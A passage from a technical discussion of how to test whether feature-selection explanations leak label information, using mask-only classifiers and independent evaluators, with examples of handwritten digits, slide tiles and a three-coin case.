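If the prediction hardly changes when the model is given only the remainder, the subset may still be sufficient, but the result doesn't support a claim that the subset was necessary. It is more worrying if the model predicts another class with near-certainty. This could be due to a wrapper, a code, or strong evidence for the other class in the remaining inputs.

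The mask-only classifier can give false alarms. A good explanation of a handwritten 7 keeps pixels along the stroke, so the mask looks like a 7. If the independent evaluator also recognizes the digit from the kept pixels, the mask result is probably harmless. On slides, where tile numbering is arbitrary, the mask-only classifier should take as input the number of selected tiles and their positions in the tissue.

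It can also miss leakage. In the three-coin example, the mask reveals only c, which alone carries no information about the label, so the classifier does no better than chance. The independent evaluator's error of 0.20 exposes the leakage, but only if one compares probabilities and not just classes. To guard against Hsia and colleagues' second attack, someone other than the selector's developer should provide the evaluator, and the developer should finish the selector before seeing the evaluator.
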